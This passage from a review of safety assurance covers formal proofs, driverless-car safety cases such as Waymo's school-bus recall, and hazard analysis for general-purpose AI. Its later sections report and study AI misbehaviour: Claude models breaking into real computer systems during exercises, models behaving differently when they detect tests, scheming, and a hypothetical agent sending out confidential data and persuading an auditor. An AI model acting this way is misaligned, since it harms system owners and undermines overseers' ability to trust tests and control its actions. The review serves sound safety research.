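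A second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Its proof covers the 53% of conditions in which satellite reception is good and the wind is light enough. Vin and colleagues spent eight hours on simulations for each analysis.

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability of meeting the top-level contract, without sensor guarantees | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| The same, with sensor guarantees | 94.59% | 99.81% |
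| Confidence in these figures | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The 94.59% combines 95.59% for perception, which comes from the proof and the tests, with an assumed 99% for the brakes. A figure of 94.59% would be far too low for a real car, since it allows failures in more than one in twenty simulated runs.

The drone had no failures in either analysis. Its result improved because the proof let the tool count 3,718 usable cases instead of 1,752 in the same time. The improvement for the braking system is harder to explain. About two and a half of the three percentage points gained come from a lower failure rate, which a larger sample should not change.

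The published counts suggest a possible cause. In conditions outside the sensor guarantees, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 valid simulations, or 5.4%. If perception never failed in conditions the guarantees cover, the analysis without guarantees should have found about 130 failures in its 3,594 valid simulations. It found 220, a difference too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes break the guarantees the proof relies on, or the two analyses differed in some other way. Checking the weather and the width of the car ahead in each of the 220 failures could show which. If the sensors do break the guarantees, the 94.59% figure is too high even for the simulated car.

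The tests also support conclusions only about the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The tool still makes revision easier, because developers who retrain the camera's network need to repeat the perception tests but not the proof about the controller.

AI has also made the proofs faster to write. The proofs for the braking system took people a significant amount of time, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for the similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to prove from the contract, and Lean checks the result, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

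### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Safeguarded AI funds a University of York project, led by Radu Calinescu, on modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

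ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. She writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for training those models went to an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification.

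ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or supports physical operations. Existing projects of this kind, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. The programme now emphasises cybersecurity and is funding eight projects in that area with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A call for more cybersecurity teams, each to receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, had a cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

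Proofs have a good precedent in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Software is easier to model than a street because engineers can read all of its code. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. Until then, success in cybersecurity will be little evidence that engineers can model pedestrians and weather well enough to support a proof about a car.

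### Whether adequate models are possible

In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby apply the standards of traditional safety engineering to AI. Those standards require engineers to understand a critical system and its hazards almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can understand.

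Guaranteed safe AI also treats the main AI system as untrusted, but it relies heavily on the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards do not avoid this problem entirely. A guard that stops a car from hitting people has to locate them, which usually requires machine learning. A guard that limits the car to 20 km/h near parked vans needs much less information, but it makes journeys slower.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. Screening DNA orders, for example, would require a model that predicts which sequences could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

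They reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. Finally, they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

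The last reply is a persuasive reason to write assumptions down, but some approaches need far fewer assumptions than others. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an attacker has to predict only one route to harm, while a safety model has to cover every route. Accidents do not require an accurate model of the world either. The Uber test vehicle in Tempe killed a woman because its model of the world was poor.

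Representing uncertainty within the model does not solve the problem of missing hazards either. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, a conceptual paper from September 2026, Ma, Huang and colleagues argue that better calibration of learned predictors, which they call world models, cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

Suppose a predictor gives a 1% chance of a hidden pedestrian at every left turn. The actual chance is 20% at the one turn in twenty that passes a parked van, and zero at the others. The predictor is calibrated, since pedestrians appear at 1% of all turns, but it still gives 1% at the turn with the van. Recalibrating it will not help, because it needs a variable for what the van hides. Ma and colleagues propose that systems should monitor whether critical assumptions still hold and, if the evidence for an action is insufficient,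 look again, wait or abandon the action. They have not tested this.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI expect AI to help build the world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these as programs that people can read and check. AI could also criticise a proposed specification or find cases where two specifications conflict. ARIA's toolkit is meant to help people and AI systems develop models together, and to show human reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

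In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Lean can reject a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, but no comparable program can check a world model against everything that happens on the road. An AI assistant that learned from ordinary driving records might well overlook reflective clothing, because few people in those records wear it.

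## 2023–2026: the full cycle in automated driving

No program can check a model of the road for omissions, so engineers have to find them by comparing the model with what happens in tests and in traffic. Burton and colleagues make this comparison part of a cycle in which every later task uses the models and can lead engineers to revise them. They expect some assurance uncertainty to remain however often engineers repeat the cycle, because the system and its surroundings are so complex. Repeating it should at least make clear how strong or weak each safety claim is.

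### From the models to the road and back

Engineers first search the models of the system and its environment for hazards. These hazards shape the design, for example by showing where one sensor needs another as backup. Engineers also use the models to calculate the figures in the requirements, as they did with the stopping-distance formula for detection at 50 metres. Testers use the models to choose which conditions to vary and which to combine, such as rain on the lens with a wet road. Any assumption in the models that could become false in use is a candidate for a runtime monitor. Test results and monitoring records then become evidence in the safety argument.

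Engineers revisit the models when road data or counter-arguments challenge them. Road data can contradict a value in a model, such as the braking rate, or contain an event that the model does not allow. A reviewer can also challenge the environment model by asking about people in reflective clothing, even if the car has never encountered any.

As with reflective clothing, how far back the engineers must go depends on whether the model already includes the condition that caused the failure. If it does not, they must go back through the hazard list, requirements, tests and monitors. A team under deadline pressure can easily skip this work because retraining often makes the immediate problem disappear.

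### A detector moves to a city with more low sun

Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 99.5% of the people in 40,000 test cases. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In 40 of those cases, or 0.1%, the sun is low and in front of the camera, and there the detector finds only 36 people, or 90%. The company now wants to start a service in a city with long east–west streets, where many journeys fall around sunrise and sunset. Low sun will make up 20% of cases there. The detector finds 99.51% of people in all other conditions, so its expected recall in the new city is:

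*0.8 × 99.51% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 97.6%*

The requirement is 98%. The detector is unchanged and the old test report is still correct, but the mix of conditions in those tests differs from the mix in the new city.

Forty cases are also too few to establish the 90% figure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so recall in the new city could be anywhere from 95.0% to 98.8%. The engineers can't tell from the old tests whether the detector would meet its requirement. They need more low-sun cases and must also revise the rest of the safety work.

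| Part of the safety work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | "Daylight" is a single condition. | Sun height, street direction and cloud determine glare, and a wet road makes it worse. |
| Hazard list | The car holds its speed towards a pedestrian. | Two hazards join the list: the car enters a junction because glare hid a red signal, and it brakes so hard that a driver behind, dazzled by the same sun, cannot stop. |
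| Requirement | Recall of 98% over all conditions together | Recall of 98% at every level of glare within the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Test set | 40 low-sun cases | 2,000 low-sun cases from the new city, on wet and dry roads |
| Safety argument | One test result supports the detection claim everywhere. | Each level of glare has its own claim, and a defeater against the new city stays open until the new results arrive. |
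| Monitor | Overall miss rate | Share of encounters in low sun, and the miss rate in those encounters |

The engineers change the requirement because an average is too easy to satisfy. Raising recall in low sun from 90% to 92% would bring the average in the new city to 98%, but the car would still miss about one person in twelve when driving into the sun. Under the new requirement, the detector has to reach 98% in low sun too. If it missed 20 people in the 2,000 new cases, the lower end of the 95% range would be about 98.5%, which would meet the requirement.

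Monitoring the share of low-sun encounters gives an early warning, because the old detector's average recall falls below 98% once that share passes about 16%. The company could estimate the share from planned routes before any car enters the city, since software can calculate the sun's position from the time, the date and the car's location. Measuring the miss rate would require another sensor to detect the people the camera missed.

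Until the detector passes, the company can restrict operation. Avoiding half of the low-sun encounters, by taking other streets or pausing the service, would raise average recall to about 98.5%. That would meet the old requirement but not the new one, because the detector would still miss one person in ten in the remaining low-sun encounters. The cars would have to avoid low sun altogether, even though it occurs at hours when many customers want to travel.

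Retraining would preserve the service, but it takes longer and can make the detector worse in other places. Suppose the new network finds 98.5% of people in low sun and 99.2% in other conditions. In the new city, recall rises to 99.1%. In the old city, where low sun is rare, the detector used to miss 500 people in every 100,000 and now misses 800. The engineers would have to reopen the safety argument for a city where nothing had gone wrong, or maintain two versions of the detector. The safest order is to restrict the service first, retrain the network, rerun the old tests along with the new ones, and lift the restriction only when the results support it.

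### BMW's use of redundancy

A real car would combine several sensors rather than depend on one camera that misses two people in a hundred. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) explains how BMW did this in its first Level 3 system and justified the result to regulators. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 allows this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

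The framework starts with a list of hazard scenarios. Engineers design a system with redundant parts, collect data on how each part performs in each scenario, and simulate many random variations to estimate the remaining risk. They then use a sensitivity analysis to find which uncertain quantities affect the risk most, so they know what to improve or measure next. The framework also covers monitoring after release. It is much like the cycle that Burton and colleagues recommend, but puts more emphasis on statistics.

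BMW wanted to avoid what Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap", in which a company builds the whole car first and then has to drive it for years to show that it is safe. They illustrate the alternative with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect the person in time. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A standard Bayesian estimate of each sensor's miss probability is:

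*(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)*

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to react when two or more sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Knowing how the system works inside reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of about 100.

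The whole saving depends on the three sensors performing independently of each other. In what they call a first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume this because the sensors use different physical principles. Their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. They also warn that their examples are somewhat less realistic because they chose them for clarity.

Even a rare shared cause of sensor failure would change the result. Low sun dazzles cameras and can also add noise to a lidar. If it blinded both in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability that the car fails to react would rise from 1.1 to about 11 in 100,000. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters would include such an event. Engineers who want to keep the hundredfold saving therefore need other evidence of independence, such as joint tests in conditions that a causal model links to more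 than one sensor.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis, so it cannot rely on a driver to take over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company approves new software and service in new cities. After approval, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it based the decision on.

In 2023, Francesca Favaro and colleagues at Waymo published the company's approach to a full safety case. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises this approach as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria at several layers. It then carries out a Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the claims, argument and evidence are reasonable and deserve trust. The dynamic part treats safety as a property that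 emerges during development, an acceptable prediction at release, and growing confidence during operation.

Treating safety at release as a prediction is sensible, because data from the road can then contradict it. But confidence in the prediction must be able to fall when that happens. Waymo's experience with school buses is a good test of whether it can, because much of the record is public.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

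Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature to stop them obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the path.

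Kelly and McDermid had warned about indirect effects of this kind. Someone who reviewed only the new prediction method might have found nothing wrong. To see the hazard in advance, engineers would have needed recorded links from the predictions to the older feature, and from that feature to the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The company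 reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The process took 38 days from the first known event to the decision to issue a correction, and 56 days until every car had it. Meanwhile, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta, where a car had driven round the front of a bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

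The Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own video. Its bus drivers had reported no problems, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but cameras on the buses' stop arms had recorded the violations. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the school year began. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove on. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place.

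Those five do not show that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. However, the district's count starts in August, and Waymo attributes the behaviour to software that most cars received in mid-September, so that software may not explain every violation. The dates of the earliest violations would help to show whether it does.

### Whether the correction worked

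School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, five more than in its November letter. Allowing for school holidays, that period contained about five weeks of classes. If the rate had stayed at the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, the expected number would be seven or eight, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The count is therefore consistent with either some improvement or no improvement.

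One of the new incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly on 12 January for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

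The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause. The November correction, as Waymo described it, changed how the car prioritises two driving rules. It might not help when a person gives the car false information. In a safety argument organised by hazard, the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus would need support for each way it could fail: the car may not recognise the bus, may misjudge what the bus is about to do, may give another rule priority, or may receive false information from a person. After an incident, engineers should review the support for all of these cases as well as repairing the one that failed.

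Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which is relevant because Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the updated software handled school buses better than human drivers. The January incident disproves a claim that the cars always obey the school-bus law, but a claim that they do better than people could still be true. A safety case has to state which claim it makes, because a safety performance indicator for better-than-human driving would compare rates, while one for full compliance would be triggered by a single violation.

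The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

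This shows that the hazard recurred, but not that it became more frequent. Most cars had the faulty software for only about two months before the correction, whereas almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and fewer school buses ran during the summer holidays.

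### Restricting operation or repairing the software

The Austin school district had asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. The restriction would have stopped service for about eight hours each school day, but it would have kept the cars away from most school buses, whatever was causing the violations. A software correction works only if the engineers have found every cause.

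Waymo did restrict operation for other hazards. Its software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, so by 20 April 2026 the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA notice.

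In late November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) attributes this to cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars are staying off freeways because Waymo has no final fix yet.

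Stopped school buses, closed lanes and police signals all involve temporary instructions that override the usual rules of the road. If engineers treated them as one category in the environment model, they could respond to a failure with one by checking how the system handles the others. It is not public whether Waymo's engineers do this.

### What outsiders can see

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the complete argument for its cars. The regulator, NHTSA, had to ask for much of what such an argument should contain. On 3 December, it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking how the cars should behave near school buses and what part remote assistants play. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, the company's tests, its measures and criteria for judging safety, and its assessment of the causes.

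NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. The Austin fleet's 19 violations would be a failure rate of about 2% if it met 1,000 stopped buses over the same period, or about 0.02% if it met 100,000. The public cannot calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the regulator's November filing marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

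The NTSB's final report should explain more, but Koopman expects such a report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo may replace the software several times before then. A regulator with access to a current safety case could check, within days of an incident, which claim had failed and whether the company had revised it.

### Legal duties to keep the case current

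As of December 2026, vehicle law in Europe is moving towards such a duty, mostly by requiring manufacturers to monitor their cars after approval. The United Nations rules for fully autonomous driving, adopted in June, require a safety case as well as monitoring and reporting in service. A manufacturer could hardly meet both requirements without ever revising its safety case. The rules are probably not yet in force, because a new UN vehicle regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after countries receive formal notice of it.

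UN Regulation No. 157, an older regulation, already applies to automated lane-keeping systems for motorways. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents, deal with gaps that appear once the cars are on the road, and update the vehicles.

Since 2022, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document their safety concept, run a safety management system that authorities can audit, and report safety-relevant events during operation. These duties cover much of what is needed to keep a safety case up to date, but a manufacturer could report an event without tracing how it affects the safety argument.

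Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to meet the Act's test for safe and lawful self-driving. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to later regulations, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

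## 2024–2026: applying the approach to general-purpose AI models

Most of the methods in the earlier sections were developed for cars. A car has one job and a known set of roads, so regulators can ask a company to show that its cars drive safely and lawfully. A general-purpose AI model has no single job or known setting. One customer may use it to summarise contracts, while another runs it as an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser. Its developers cannot list every use in advance, so they have no operational design domain (ODD) from which to derive hazards, requirements and tests. Applying the earlier methods to these models therefore requires a different starting point.

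### Abilities and behaviour that tests can miss

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train a large language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. A new prompt or tool may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, so a claim that the model cannot do something is always provisional. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, and the version in use is then no longer the one the company tested.

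Test results are also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose engineers see no harmful action in 3,000 independent test runs. If the runs are typical of real use, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that harmful actions occur in at most about 0.1% of runs. But if the model detects 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 runs are evidence of its behaviour in use, and the limit rises to about 1%. If it detects every test, the results support no limit, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

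A model can also make the opposite error and mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

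To test whether this explained its behaviour, Anthropic edited the record of the incident and reran the model from that point, which is an intervention in the causal-modelling sense. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because of what the models wrote, and now regrets making such strong claims on that basis.

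Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs when Anthropic recreated the situation, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% may therefore overstate how often they would harm a real target, just as good behaviour in an obvious test may understate it.

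### STPA step by step

Even without an ODD, engineers can describe who or what controls the model. Nancy Leveson's alternative to arguments for safety starts from such a description. She and John Thomas set out the method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in a 2018 handbook. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It has four steps:

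1. Engineers list the losses that the people affected will not accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard round to get a constraint, such as "the agent must not send confidential data outside the company".
2. They draw the control structure. It shows each controller, which may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, along with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives.
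3. For each command, or control action, they ask four questions about how it could cause a hazard.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen.

The questions in the third step are the same for any system. The table applies them to the automated car and to one of the control actions Mylius analyses.

| How the control action could be unsafe | The car brakes | A security team shuts down an AI agent |
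|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command. | The car does not brake for a pedestrian. | The agent sends out confidential data and the team leaves it running. |
| Someone gives it when it does harm. | The car brakes hard with another vehicle close behind. | The team shuts down an agent that has done nothing wrong. |
| It comes at the wrong time. | The car brakes too late. | The team waits after detecting an attempt. |
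| It lasts for the wrong time. | The car releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front of it. | The team keeps the agent offline long after fixing the problem. |

Mylius considers an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read the company's confidential code. Mylius takes 18 hazards from a threat model, focuses on one, the agent sending data outside the company, and examines four unsafe control actions in detail.

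Several of the resulting scenarios have little to do with the model's abilities. In one, the security team detects an attempt to take data but delays the shutdown because a project is urgent and the team lacks the authority to stop it. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and no check reveals the failure. A test of the model alone would miss both of these. In a third, the agent persuades an auditor to approve suspicious work.

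Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The comparison is a weak test, because the published safety case that Mylius started from was a sketch that its writers did not intend to be exhaustive. A Google pilot study on the reliability of its services provides some practical evidence. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made with hindsight and concerns outages rather than the behaviour of AI models.

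### From control actions to claims

Mylius also describes a pattern for turning the analysis into a safety case. Each level of the analysis becomes a level of claims. For the late shutdown, the claims might run as follows, with evidence invented for illustration:

| Level | Claim or evidence |
|---|---|
| System | The agent is safe to use for research inside the company. |
| Loss | The company does not lose confidential code. |
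| Hazard | The agent does not send confidential data outside the company. |
| Control action | The security team shuts the agent down if it tries. |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not delay the shutdown. |
| Loss scenario | Pressure to finish a project cannot hold the team back. |
| Evidence | In ten unannounced drills, the engineer on duty stopped the agent within five minutes without asking for permission. |

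Suppose the company later decides that a research manager must approve every shutdown. The engineers add the manager to the control structure, identify the control action that the new rule affects, and ask the four questions again. They find that the drills no longer support the claim about delay, because they took place under the old rule. Claims about clearing the agent's memory do not change. Kelly and McDermid's procedure also follows a change through the argument, but here the engineers start from a model of the organisation, so they can trace a change in someone's authority as easily as a change in the software.

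Any gap in the first step carries through to the rest of the pattern. All six losses in Mylius's example belong to the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis may include other people's losses. If the agent harmed a stranger on the internet, these claims would cover the event only as damage to the company's reputation, finances or legal position.

### Safety cases for models and for whole systems

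Researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. The two most influential proposals, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues, both justified the idea by its record in older industries such as nuclear power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic the same year.

Two kinds of argument received most of the attention. An inability argument uses tests to support the claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A control argument is based on the claim that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. An inability argument is simpler, but it no longer holds once the model gains the dangerous ability.

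AI companies already had safety frameworks that stated which abilities would require stronger protection. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies use these frameworks and their safety cases to update each other. A company would write a safety case before further development, before internal use and before release. If the case did not show that the framework's required protection was sufficient, the company would strengthen the framework. When Pistillo wrote this in January 2025, no frontier company had published a safety case. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that companies had less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance.

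All these proposals concern the model more than the product that uses it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* covers both with four arguments. One deals with ethics, including trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy. Another deals with the whole system, including its hazards, backups and human oversight. The other two deal with AI models, one for those trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Grounded" means that claims about AI have to connect to established safety practice, such as requirements derived from hazards.

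A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters might rely on the developer's evidence that the model seldom invents facts. It would still need its own argument that a doctor will notice a wrong dose before the letter goes out. A safety case for the model alone cannot include this argument, because the developer does not know how much time the hospital's doctors have to check each letter.

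Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They also describe patterns for four recurring problems: abilities discovered through testing, tasks with no known right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. They apply the approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders.

An AI that evaluates tenders cannot be checked against right answers, because nobody has a list of the bids that deserved to win. Engineers can instead argue that the AI is no worse than the people who did the work before. Suppose two human panels choose the same winner in 80 of 100 past tenders, and the AI agrees with each panel in 79 (invented figures). This supports the claim that the AI is about as consistent as a panel. But if the panels unfairly favour large firms and the AI has learned to do the same, their close agreement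 will hide the bias. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody formally certified the human baseline either.

For models that keep changing, Lee and colleagues connect claims to live measurements. They draw on earlier research on managing frontier safety cases dynamically, in which Carmen Cârlan and colleagues extended the dynamic safety cases of 2015 to frontier AI.

### The objection from safety engineering

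*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that frontier safety cases borrow the name of an established method without enough of its content. Its main criticism is that most proposals start the argument too late, with a finished model, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, the argument begins during design. An aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and passing its tests is only part of the evidence.

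Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, test evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Another problem is deciding how severe harm must be to count as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which can cause harm at any scale, becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level.

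In their alternative, developers track each hazard through development, release and operation. They first try to remove the hazard, then reduce the risk, and finally record who accepts the risk that remains. As an example of reducing risk, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The lower figure comes from tests, so its value as a measure of the risk to be accepted depends on whether the models behaved in those tests as they would in use.

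The novelty of AI is a partial reply to the critics. Aerospace engineers know which design decisions keep a wing attached, but AI developers often cannot say which training decisions produce a behaviour. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified its actions, and found no single cause. It found that more training on alignment, meaning behaviour that matches what people intend, reduced the tendency in a separate evaluation. Developers can therefore get evidence from development, as the critics want, but it is much weaker than a stress calculation for a wing.

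Others had already moved towards the critics' position. Pistillo wanted safety cases at several stages of development, and Mylius used an established hazard analysis method. Feakins and colleagues present a diagram with two hazardous events as an illustration, but they have not shown that it would lead to a safer model than the arguments they criticise.

### Automatic checks on each release

Safety cases that people update by hand cannot keep up with a company that releases a new version every week. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes an automatic release gate, a program that blocks any version whose evidence does not meet a written policy. Each piece of evidence is a machine-readable record containing the property, the measure, the result, a description, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the tested file. If developers retrain the model, the fingerprint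 no longer matches and the old result does not count. After a change, the software rechecks only the parts of the system that the change affects.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

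*(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92*

This figure describes the documents, not the answers users receive. If half the questions concern the topics in the new documents, the documents used to answer them have an average accuracy of only 87.5%. The gate must therefore account for what users ask, just as the estimate for a pedestrian detector depends on which pedestrians the car encounters.

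The rules for combining results also need review. When two models vote on an answer, Zhao suggests using the lower of their scores as a cautious estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, its score could be as low as 0.4 (0.8 + 0.6 − 1).

After release, a monitor in the example detects that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%. Zhao says the probable cause is that users have begun to ask about topics the documents do not cover well. If so, returning to the previous version may not help, because the rise did not come from a change in the software. Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for measurable evidence and suggests adding signed expert reviews for matters such as ethics.

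### Contracts for agents

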